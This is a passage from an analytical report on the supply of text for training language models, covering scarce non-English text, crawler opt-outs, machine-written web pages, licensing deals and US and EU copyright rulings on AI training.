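| All photographs and video, published totals | 250 trillion | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
| All photographs and video, with 30 tokens per second | 650 trillion | 2.3 years | 3.8 years |

The estimate of two to three months for speech is more reliable because transcripts are ordinary text. The last two rows include private photographs and depend on the 7% traffic share, so the five to eight months for YouTube is a better estimate for pictures and video.

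The delay is probably even shorter than that. Khandelwal and colleagues found that training on the same images or audio more than twice adds very little, whereas the published forecast assumes that repetition triples the value of text. If repetition doubles the value of images, the delay falls to three to six months. Most of the experiments with a fixed amount of text are also consistent with a transfer value of zero, in which case there would be no delay.

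## Languages with little text

The totals so far combine all languages. English has trillions of words online, but many languages have fewer than a million.

### The share of English

The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet (OBDILCI, 2025) estimates that English makes up only 20% of the web, compared with 45% of Common Crawl. It puts Chinese second at 19% and Spanish third at 7.7%, with a margin of error of ±20%.

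Common Crawl uses a program to detect the main language of each page in its crawl, then counts the pages in each language. Its figure is therefore only as representative as the crawl itself. The crawler finds new pages by following links from old ones, and Common Crawl acknowledges that it collects too much English.

OBDILCI's figure is modeled from how many people speak each language and how many of them are online. According to OBDILCI's *English@Web*, a language's share of web content is rarely less than half or more than twice its share of internet users. That rule may fail where people write mostly in closed apps or in a second language. The 45% is therefore the better guide to the text developers already have, while the 20% is at best a guide to what they could still find.

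### From English to Nuer

In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) cleaned the non-English text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots and counted the words in each language. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* estimates that FineWeb, the English counterpart, contains 11.5 trillion words. The two smallest counts in the table come from Burchell and colleagues' HPLT 2.0 dataset.

| Language | Words | Equivalent in 80,000-word novels |
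|---|---|---|
| English | 11.5 trillion | 144 million |
| Russian | 589 billion | 7.4 million |
| Hindi | 11 billion | 140,000 |
| Swahili | 570 million | 7,100 |
| Māori | 87 million | 1,100 |
| Nuer (South Sudan and Ethiopia) | 393,000 | 5 |

The English figure is somewhat inflated because FineWeb, unlike FineWeb2, keeps copies of a page from different crawls. The number of speakers explains little of the remaining difference in the amount of text. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, yet Dutch has nearly seven times as much text in FineWeb2.

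HPLT 3.0 is similarly uneven when measured in tokens. Oepen and colleagues count 16 trillion for English, 584 billion for French, 73 billion for Finnish and 3.2 billion for Basque.

Ten languages account for about four fifths of FineWeb2. The dataset covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 have at least 10,000 documents.

### Mislabelled and religious text

Even these small counts are too high, because much of the text counted is actually in other languages. Dataset builders sort pages with a program that guesses the language from short sequences of letters. Suppose 100 of a million pages are in a small language. If the program finds all 100 but also wrongly assigns one in a thousand of the other pages to that language, the resulting dataset has 100 correct pages and about 1,000 wrong ones.

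Penedo and colleagues report that pages in the wrong language sometimes make up more than 90% of a small language's data. To find them, they listed words that are common in each language and rare elsewhere, then looked for documents containing none of these words. In about a third of the languages, such documents made up more than 10% of the data, and the team removed most of them. Some errors probably remain. FineWeb2 has 506 million words labeled as Middle High German, nearly as many as it has for Swahili. People stopped speaking Middle High German about five centuries ago, so most of this text is probably not Middle High German.

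Closely related languages are especially hard to tell apart. Oepen and colleagues asked speakers to inspect samples of HPLT 3.0 and estimated from their answers that 66 to 75% of the documents labeled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian. The identification program had no label for Serbian in Latin script. This mistake may do little harm, because Bosnian and Serbian speakers understand each other easily, but 19 to 31% of the documents labeled Asturian were also in another language, often Spanish.

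Much of the correctly labelled text comes from very few sources. In 70% of FineWeb2's language and script combinations, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. This is partly because the Bible was the only clean text available to train language identification programs for many languages, so the programs may fail to recognise ordinary writing.

Boilerplate is not clearly more common in languages with little text. Inspectors of the HPLT 3.0 dataset found leftovers such as menus and cut-off sentences in an estimated 7 to 16% of Yoruba documents, compared with 29 to 43% of English ones.

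### Machine-translated pages

Website owners can translate a page into dozens of languages at almost no cost. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) looked for such translations in CCMatrix, a collection of matching sentence pairs from Common Crawl. They joined the pairs into groups, so that an English sentence with a Spanish and a Portuguese translation became one group of three. The groups contained 6.4 billion different sentences in 90 languages.

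Of the translated sentences, 57% had versions in at least three languages, but only 9.4% of all the English sentences in the underlying crawls had any translation. In the ten languages with the least text, the average translated sentence appeared in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten languages with the most text.

Sentences that appear in many languages seem to be machine translated. A program that scores translation quality gave an average of 68.3 to sentences found in eight or more languages, compared with 74.5 for those found in only two. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of the web in small languages. The original text was often poor too. When the team searched for the sources of a sample of the sentences, most came from shallow English articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy, which publishers had probably produced for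 advertising revenue.

The evidence for small languages is indirect, because the quality scores cover only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and the crawls date from 2017 to 2020, before chatbots. Later evidence comes from Wikipedia, a main source of text for many small languages. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that volunteers on four African-language editions said 40 to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine estimated that more than two thirds of the Inuktitut edition's pages longer than several sentences had machine-translated parts.

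### More tokens per word

A token count also exaggerates how much people have written in some languages. Tokenizers usually have single tokens for common English words but cut words in other languages into several pieces. Dividing FineWeb2's token counts by its word counts gives 1.3 tokens per word in French and 2.4 in Finnish, although Finnish words are also longer. The extra tokens increase the computation a model needs to read the same number of words. Oepen and colleagues could not test one existing model on Armenian and Georgian because its tokenizer produced so many tokens that the computer ran out of memory.

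Before a tokenizer learns its tokens, a fixed rule divides the text into chunks, and no token can cross from one chunk to the next. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) shows that such a rule limits how compactly a tokenizer can represent scripts that write vowels as signs attached to consonants. More training text would not remove this limit.

Estimates that convert bytes into tokens at a fixed rate also distort comparisons between languages. In FineWeb2, a Hindi word takes about 11 bytes and a French word about 5, mainly because computers use three bytes for each Hindi character. The same number of words would therefore count as about twice as many tokens in Hindi as in French.

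### The shortage of Chinese text

*China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, August 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, reports that Chinese developers are running short of good text in their own language. It says that Chinese makes up 1.3% of global web content, a figure from W3Techs, a company that surveys websites. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5%.

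W3Techs counts websites, not the amount of text on them. According to OBDILCI, it assigns one language to each site, judges the language from the home page and samples only the million most visited sites. A site with versions in ten languages can therefore count as English. The choice of sample also greatly affects the results. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts Chinese at 19% of the whole web but 2.8% of the most visited sites. OBDILCI is promoting its own figures against those of W3Techs, but other counts also give Chinese a larger share than W3Techs does, including *What languages does the web speak?* by Dataprovider, a company that crawls websites itself.

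| Source | What it measures | Chinese for every 100 of English |
|---|---|---|
| W3Techs | Popular websites | 2.6 |
| FineWeb and FineWeb2 | Words in cleaned Common Crawl text | 4.7 |
| Dataprovider | Websites in its own crawl | 20 |
| OBDILCI | Web content, from a model | 95 |

FineWeb2 has 544 billion words of Chinese, more than it has of any other language except Russian. Common Crawl still seems to miss much of the Chinese web, since Burchell and colleagues got more Chinese text from the Internet Archive.

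Developers may still be short of text if they cannot access most of what people write. Stan reports that WeChat and Douyin, two of China's largest platforms, do not share data with outside developers, and that publishers are adding bans on AI training. This could explain why crawlers find so little Chinese text even though so many Chinese speakers are online.

In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving cars and robots. Given these subjects, the plan will probably help specialised models more than it increases the supply of general Chinese prose. Chinese developers have built large datasets despite the shortage of Chinese text. The largest disclosed, used for Alibaba's Qwen3, has far more tokens than the Chinese text in any open collection.

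### How often a model can reuse scarce text

A developer with little text in one language can mix it with plenty of text in another. Sedova, Seto and colleagues studied such mixtures in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), using more than 2,000 training runs and models with 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments they limited German text to between 50 million and 1 billion unique tokens and filled the rest of the training with English text that never repeated. They also tested French, Swahili and specialised subjects such as mathematics.

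If U is the number of unique German tokens, D the total number of tokens the model reads and h the share of German in the mixture, the model reads the German text r times:

r = h·D/U

With 50 million German tokens available, the model with 101 million parameters performed best when German made up 9.5% of the training mixture. It trained on about 10 billion tokens in total, so it repeated the German text 19 times. The model with 539 million parameters trained on five times as many tokens and performed best with 1.9% German, or about 20 passes through the German text.

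In the German experiments, the best number of passes over the data rose with the length of training, reaching 15 to 20. With too many passes, the loss on new German text began to rise. Larger models reached that point sooner, but their best loss was still lower than that of smaller models.

For a model of fixed size, Sedova and colleagues describe the loss on German with two formulas:

D' = (1 − h)·D + τ·U·[1 + R\*·(1 − e^(−(r−1)/R\*))]

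L = E + A/D'^a + γ·h

D' is the effective amount of data. Its first part counts the English tokens, which are always new. The part in square brackets is Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text, and τ is the value of a new German token relative to an English one. The term γ·h is a penalty that grows with h, the share of German. Raising h replaces English text with further passes over the German text. This helps at first, because German text is more useful than English for predicting German, but each further pass adds less, while new English text keeps its value.

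The group fitted the formula to the first half of each training run and used it to predict the second half. For German, it explained 95% of the variation in loss, measured with more weight on runs with heavy repetition. The older formula, which treats repeated text as new, explained 78%. The new formula is less reliable for choosing a mixture. In the median case, a developer who used it for this would waste 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mixture in the experiments, but would waste 88% with the older formula.

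Sedova and colleagues found that further passes over the same text stop helping at all after 15 to 20. They contrast this with the usual advice to stop at four, but that advice is about when repeated text stops being almost as good as new text. German is also an easy test, because it is closely related to English and its web text is fairly clean.

In another experiment, the group varied how strictly it filtered documents for quality. After 30 billion training tokens, a model trained on a mixture that included the best 10% of documents had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for a model whose mixture included only the best 1%, which were repeated more often. Developers with little text in a language should therefore be careful about discarding any of it.

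Reusing a small language's text takes very little compute. At two tokens per word, FineWeb2 has about 1.1 billion tokens of Swahili. Twenty passes over them would make up less than 0.1% of a 30-trillion-token training run.

### Help from other languages, translation and speakers

Some of what a model learns from one language carries over to another. Sedova and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Skyler Seto and others, who found that good text in a second language can partly replace text in a language that has little. Sedova and colleagues always used English as the second language in their own bilingual experiments, so they cannot show whether a closely related language would help more.

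Developers often train on whatever related text they have. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) describes a dataset for South Africa's eleven official written languages. Afrikaans and English make up about 84% of its tokens. The team tried limiting the text in those two languages, but went back to the uneven mixture to avoid losing good text.

Machine translation can produce far more text in a language than its speakers have put online. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a dataset of 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, machine-translated from 155 million English documents. This is equivalent to more than a third of the non-English text in HPLT 3.0. But the 36 languages largely share the same source documents, which contain only about 0.1 trillion tokens of English if they are as long as typical web pages. A model can learn from the dataset how to express things in Finnish, but it will learn little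 about Finland that English speakers haven't already written.

Developers who filter out machine-translated web pages may still add new machine translations, because they can choose good source documents and use newer translation programs. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) translates high-quality English web text into languages including Swahili and Welsh, on the hypothesis that the important patterns survive translation errors. The method translates each sentence separately, so the sentences may fit together poorly.

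Translation programs also need examples. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) extends machine translation to 1,600 languages and tests small starter datasets for five African ones, including Wolof and Yoruba. People speak more than 7,000 languages, so most still lack machine translation.

Speakers can help find text that crawlers have missed. Since December 2024, Common Crawl has asked speakers of languages other than English to submit addresses of websites in their languages. Language communities also helped create the test in Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), which measures how well programs identify 109 languages on real web pages. Better identification would recover pages that dataset builders now assign to the wrong language, but neither project creates new text. For languages that are rarely written, someone would have to record or write the material first.

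### Exhaustion dates outside English

If OBDILCI's share for English is right, the world's stock could be up to 2.25 times the published estimate. That would delay exhaustion by 11 months if datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, or 18 months if they grow 1.7-fold. Nearly all the extra text would be in languages that already have a lot, such as Chinese and Spanish. OBDILCI attributes only 1.76% of web content to languages outside the 361 in its model, and adding that much text to the stock would delay exhaustion by about a week.

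For models trained on a single language, text ran short years ago in most languages. GPT-3's dataset in 2020 was four times as large as all the Finnish text in HPLT 3.0, and Chinchilla's in 2022 was more than twice as large as all the French text. When Penedo and colleagues wanted to compare earlier datasets by training small models on 30 billion tokens each, only two of the four cleaned collections had enough Hindi to avoid excessive repetition, and none had enough Swahili.

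## How blocked crawlers and machine-written pages shrink the usable web

Every year, people publish new web pages, old pages disappear, and some site owners block the crawlers that collect training data. Language models now write many of the new pages, and those pages add nothing to the stock of human text.

### New pages and dead links

Villalobos and colleagues assume, on indirect evidence, that the amount of text on the indexed web grows by 0 to 10% a year. Global internet traffic grew by 24% in 2016, but most traffic comes from people reading and watching, so they treat that rate as an upper limit. Google's index has stayed stable in size despite link rot, which suggests that people may add new pages at around 10% a year. Faster growth would mean that the average user was writing much more every year, yet tweets per user, for example, have stayed about the same.

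Between 2 and 16% of links break each year, but the text isn't always lost. The owner may have moved the page, and a developer that saved a copy still has it. Broken links therefore mainly hurt developers that start crawling late.

Growth this slow barely changes the exhaustion date because datasets grow so much faster. If both grow exponentially, they meet after

years = log(S/D) / log(g/w)

Suppose the stock is 300 trillion tokens today and the largest dataset is Qwen3's, at 36 trillion. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, they reach a constant stock in 2.4 years and a stock growing by 10% a year in 2.7 years, a difference of less than four months. If they grow 1.7-fold a year, the difference is ten months. Villalobos and colleagues point out that a decade of 20% growth instead of 10% would make the stock only about 2.4 times as large, an increase that datasets match in a single year.

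### How sites refuse crawlers

Site owners usually refuse crawlers with a robots.txt file, a text file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Crawlers identify themselves by names such as OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. The convention dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022, but crawlers can ignore it.

Terms of service can be more precise, for example by allowing search engines but forbidding AI training. An owner may be able to enforce them in court, though most crawlers ignore such terms. A login or paywall keeps out any crawler without an account. Owners can also block crawlers at the network level, where the company that delivers a site's pages identifies crawlers and sends them nothing.

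Many website owners object to AI crawlers because they get few visitors in return for the pages crawled. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 data from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site. The ratio was 1,700 to one for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 to one for Anthropic's.

### The first measurement of opt-outs

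In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured how much training text came from sites that refuse AI crawlers. They examined 14,000 web domains behind the open datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 of these supplied the most tokens, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of the domains found in all three datasets. They used the Internet Archive's saved copies to trace each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt file barred at least one of several AI developers or web archives from the whole site.

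| Tokens from | Restricted in 2023 | Restricted in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | about 1% | 5 to 7% |
| The largest domains | under 3% | 20 to 33% |
| News sites among the largest domains | 3% | nearly 45% |

Most of the increase came after OpenAI and Google announced names for their AI crawlers in mid-2023, which gave owners something specific to block.

No single developer lost this much. Among the largest domains in C4, the restrictions covered 25.9% of tokens for OpenAI, 13.3% for Anthropic and for Common Crawl, and 1.0% for Google's search crawler. On 4.5% of websites, owners mistakenly barred two crawler names that Anthropic does not use but left out its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

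Terms of service restricted far more text, 45 to 55% of all tokens. But that range includes milder restrictions, such as a ban on building competing services, and the estimate for RefinedWeb has a margin of error of 30 percentage points.

### Opt-outs since 2024

Longpre and colleagues predicted that robots.txt files would restrict another 2 to 4% of all tokens by April 2025. In the best check of this prediction, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) found that sites refusing AI crawlers in January 2025 supplied 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu. This fits the prediction, although they used a different dataset and list of crawlers.

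Newer studies mostly count sites instead of tokens. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most popular sites barred GPTBot completely. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million sites with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German addresses in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic, and popular sites opted out 4 to 13 times as often as others.

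Many site owners didn't choose to opt out themselves. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, apparently added an opt-out to its customers' files in August or September 2026. Without that default setting, the Czech rate would have been 0.8%. Developers probably lose little without small shops' product pages, so the number of sites opting out can rise quickly while the supply of useful text hardly changes.

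Studies that take their list of sites from Common Crawl also miss many sites that opt out, because a site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler rarely appears in the archive. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, Lawenda found that 4.3% of working sites opted out, compared with 2.9% of those on the Common Crawl list.

None of these counts includes network blocking, which does not appear in a robots.txt file. In July 2025 Cloudflare began to block AI training crawlers by default on new domains. It also lets site owners charge crawlers for access. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that Cloudflare's network serves more than 20% of the web, and that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025.

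A year later Cloudflare announced narrower defaults. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September 2026 new domains would block training crawlers on pages with advertisements but still admit search crawlers. The company also planned to treat crawlers that do both, such as Googlebot, as training crawlers, which would have forced site owners to choose between refusing AI training and appearing in Google's search results.

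Cloudflare dropped that plan in September, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026). Site owners can now use a robots.txt rule to refuse AI training and still appear in search results. Google and Apple respect such refusals, and Microsoft plans to have Bing do so from early 2027. Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, while under 1% refuse search. If Cloudflare serves a fifth of all sites, its customers' blocks on AI training cover about 3.4% of all sites.

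### Whether crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt on a busy university website. They made the site's robots.txt file stricter every two weeks and recorded what the crawlers did. In the last two weeks, the file barred most crawlers from every page, so those that complied would have fetched only that file.

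| Crawler | Operator | Requests that obeyed the full ban |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 3% |

GPTBot complied much less with an earlier, partial ban, when about 70% of its requests went to forbidden pages. The results come from one website, and some of the requests that broke the rules may have come from impostors, since any program can use another crawler's name. A developer could also collect forbidden pages without naming its crawler, which this test would not detect. Robots.txt files therefore withhold the most text from developers that identify their crawlers honestly and follow the rules.

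### What models lose without the blocked sites

Fan and colleagues tested whether leaving out sites that refused AI crawlers makes a model worse. They trained one model on the full FineWeb-Edu dataset and another on a version without those sites. Both had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first averaged 42.5 and the second 42.8, so removing the sites made no clear difference. When the group also removed 1,158 news publishers, which accounted for another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6.

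Copying partly explains this result. Other websites republish news articles, and roughly 70% of the documents that shared long passages with New York Times articles remained in the dataset after the newspaper's own site was removed.

Medicine was an exception. The group took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the blocked medical sites. Including those sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. The gain on biomedical research questions did not appear in a shorter training run, so some of it may be chance.

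These experiments show what happens when a developer loses certain kinds of text but still has plenty of others, because the models in each comparison were trained on the same number of tokens. A developer that had already used all the available text would also have less text to train on.

### How far blocking moves the exhaustion date

The delay formula also works for losses. The table starts from 100 trillion usable unique tokens and assumes that developers lose the same share of old and new text.

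| Share of text lost | Unique tokens left | Date moves earlier at 2.4-fold growth | Date moves earlier at 1.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 trillion | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 25% | 75 trillion | 4 months | 6.5 months |
| 50% | 50 trillion | 9.5 months | 16 months |

The first row is close to what Longpre and colleagues measured for robots.txt files in 2024. A 25% loss would require other websites to block crawlers as often as the largest domains did, and a 50% loss would also require developers to obey terms of service.

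Old crawls reduce the loss from blocking. Common Crawl follows a site's robots.txt file at the time of each visit, and its archive goes back to 2008, so it still holds pages from many sites that now block it. A developer that keeps those pages loses only what the sites have published since they blocked the crawler. If the web gained 10 trillion usable tokens in a year and sites blocked a quarter of them, the loss would be 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2.5% of a stock of 100 trillion. Some developers choose to exclude the old pages too. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers applied current refusals to old crawls, which removed more text in English than in other languages.

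Blocking therefore reduces the supply of recent and specialist text most. An archive from 2022 can't contain a drug trial or an election from 2026, and the sites that cover such subjects are among the most likely to refuse crawlers. In the work by Fan and colleagues, the domains that lost the most documents were mainly about news, science, technology and health. Blocking may also lower the average reliability of the news that remains. Lawenda cites a study in which 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites.

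### How much new text is machine-written

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots through a detector, which estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote or heavily edited a text. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the share was 35%.

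The second figure is less certain because only 10 to 15% of pages have a publication date. It is therefore based on at most about 1,500 pages, and dated pages may differ from the rest. But the Pew Research Center notes that researchers who used the Internet Archive also got 35% for newly published websites.

The detector also makes mistakes. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people must have written. A more accurate commercial version agreed with it on 96% of pages, but two detectors that flagged pages at random, at the same rates as these two, would still agree about 90% of the time because most pages are clearly human-written.

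Machine-written text makes up a larger share of articles than of web pages in general. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which also uses Common Crawl, reports that 49.9% of new articles in early 2026 were written mainly by models. That share had stayed near 50% for five quarters, possibly because machine-written articles do badly in search results. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on about 9% of .com pages in early 2026, but on about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

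Machine-written pages barely affect the exhaustion date. If the web grows by 10% a year and models write 35% of the new text, the human part grows by 6.5%. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, this brings the date forward by about six weeks. Separating these pages from human text is a bigger problem, because training repeatedly on model output can make models worse. A filter that wrongly rejects 1% of human text would remove only 1 trillion of 100 trillion tokens, but it would also let some machine-written pages through. Many flagged pages also mix human and machine work. If a doctor has a chatbot tidy up an article about an unusual case, a strict filter would discard the doctor's knowledge along with the chatbot's wording.

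### Questions that people no longer ask in public

People also write less in public when they can ask a chatbot instead. The best-documented example is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿, reports that new questions fell from over 200,000 a month to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. However, it also gives 200,000 as the site's peak, in 2014, so some of the decline probably came before ChatGPT.

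The article also cites a study of 24,304 active contributors over the 17 months after the launch. The most skilled and respected users were more likely than others to leave, and the share of unanswered questions rose from 19.9% to 25.7%.

The drop in questions removes very few tokens. If a question and its answers total 1,000 tokens, 150,000 fewer questions a month means 1.8 billion fewer tokens a year, or about 0.002% of the usable stock. But old answers don't cover software released last month, and models need people to solve new problems and write down how. Programmers still describe such problems to chatbots, but only the chatbot's owner can collect those conversations.

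## Licences, court rulings and the price of text

A website owner who blocks crawlers can still license the text to a developer. A licence may cover text that was never on the open web, such as a publisher's archive. It may also give the developer permission to use pages it has already crawled, a cleaner copy than a crawler can extract, or protection from a lawsuit. These other benefits may be worth paying for, but only text from outside the open web adds to the stock and can delay its exhaustion.

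### The main deals

The table lists some of the best-known licences. The 2026 entries come from *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), and the earlier ones come from company statements and press reports of the time.

| Text | Parties | Reported price | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | over $250 million over five years | answers and training |
| News | New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | $20 to 25 million a year | answers and training |
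| News | News Corp and Meta, 2026 | up to $50 million a year | Meta's AI products |
| News | Reach and Amazon, 2026 | depends on usage | the Nova model and the Alexa assistant |
| Forum posts | Reddit and Google, 2024 | about $60 million a year | training and live access |
| Academic books and journals | Taylor & Francis and Microsoft, 2024 | $10 million at first, then yearly payments to 2027 | improving AI systems |
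| Books | HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 a title for three years | training |
| Images and video | Shutterstock and several developers, from 2022 | $25 to 50 million each | training |

More news deals followed in late 2026. The magazine publisher Condé Nast signed a multi-year licence with Meta, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). Anthropic paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, for the first time, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026).

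Many of these agreements have little to do with pretraining. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) interviews Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licences and finds that training is becoming less common in them. Developers increasingly pay for the right to look up an article when a user asks a question and to use it in the answer. Google may be an exception, since MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) describes it as seeking wider permissions that would include training.

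Even the largest licensing deals cover little text. If News Corp's papers publish 2,000 articles a day of 1,000 tokens each, which is a guess, they produce 0.7 billion tokens a year, and a 20-year archive holds about 15 billion. Reddit has far more, with over 1 billion posts and 16 billion comments by its own count before its 2024 stock market listing. If posts average 100 tokens and comments 40, that is about 0.7 trillion tokens, or 0.7% of the 100 trillion usable unique tokens on the indexed web. Much of Reddit's text was already in old crawls.

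### Bartz v. Anthropic

The best evidence of what developers do without a licence comes from an August 2024 lawsuit by the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors against Anthropic. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the company built its library. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies of books: 196,640 from Books3, at least 5 million from Library Genesis and at least 2 million from the Pirate Library Mirror.

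Anthropic later grew wary of training on pirated books. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey asked major publishers about licences that spring but let the talks lapse. Anthropic instead bought millions of printed books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

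Anthropic called its book-scanning plan Project Panama and wanted to keep it quiet, according to planning documents that became public in January 2026 and are quoted in *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan* (Price, 2026). *Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted a contractor to scan 500,000 to 2 million books in six months. At 125,000 tokens each, those books would contain about 60 to 250 billion tokens.

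The case depended on fair use, a rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup applied these factors separately to each of Anthropic's uses of the books.

Alsup found that training was fair use. The authors had argued that models would flood the market with competing books. Alsup replied that the same complaint could be made about teaching schoolchildren to write well. The authors had also argued that Anthropic was destroying a market for training licences. Alsup accepted that such a market could develop, but held that copyright law gives authors no right to it. This holding matters most for licensing because it means a developer with a lawful copy doesn't have to pay again to train on it. But the authors had not alleged that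 Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if it had.

Scanning the printed books was also fair use, because each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and destroyed. Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use.

That exposed Anthropic to damages of up to $150,000 a book, as the programmer Simon Willison points out, or $72 billion for the 482,000 books that qualified. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement in July 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book and reports that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of the books. The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest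 known in a US copyright case, although some objectors thought it too small.

Roughly $101.5 million of the Anthropic settlement goes to lawyers' fees (Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*). The first payments, about 70% of each award, were scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. The settlement resolves past claims but does not license future training. Some authors who left the settlement are still suing.

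### When a developer needs a licence

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI developer in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, but rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren. Chhabria thought that training could be unlawful if it led to a flood of machine-written competitors, and Meta won largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of such a flood. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depend on the facts of each case. It also cites a US Copyright Office report, according to which some training may be fair use and some may not.

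The first American appeals court to rule on whether training on copyrighted text is fair use decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence had built a search engine for legal research. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos using thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Headnotes are short summaries of legal points that editors attach to court opinions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that this was not fair use, because Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete directly with it.

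*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The case differs greatly from one about a chatbot, because Ross's program only returned passages from court opinions and wrote nothing of its own. Ross also sold the program to the same customers as Westlaw, so the ruling is a greater threat to a developer that trains on a medical reference work and sells medical answers than to one that trains on novels.

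As of November 2026, US courts had not settled whether training AI on copyrighted text is fair use, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). In *AI and Copyrights* (2026), CCIA, a trade association of technology companies that argues for fair use, calls the combined lawsuits against OpenAI the most important chance to settle the question.

EU law gives copyright owners more control than US law does. A 2019 directive lets developers copy text for data mining if they have lawful access to it, unless the owner has opted out. For online text, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Developers may therefore need a licence in Europe because of an opt-out that has no clear legal force in the US. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data.

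European and American judges may also disagree about memorised text. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics, and held that the data-mining exception did not cover the copies inside the models. Alsup had assumed that Anthropic's models memorised the authors' books almost word for word, but still ruled that the training was fair use.

### What a token costs

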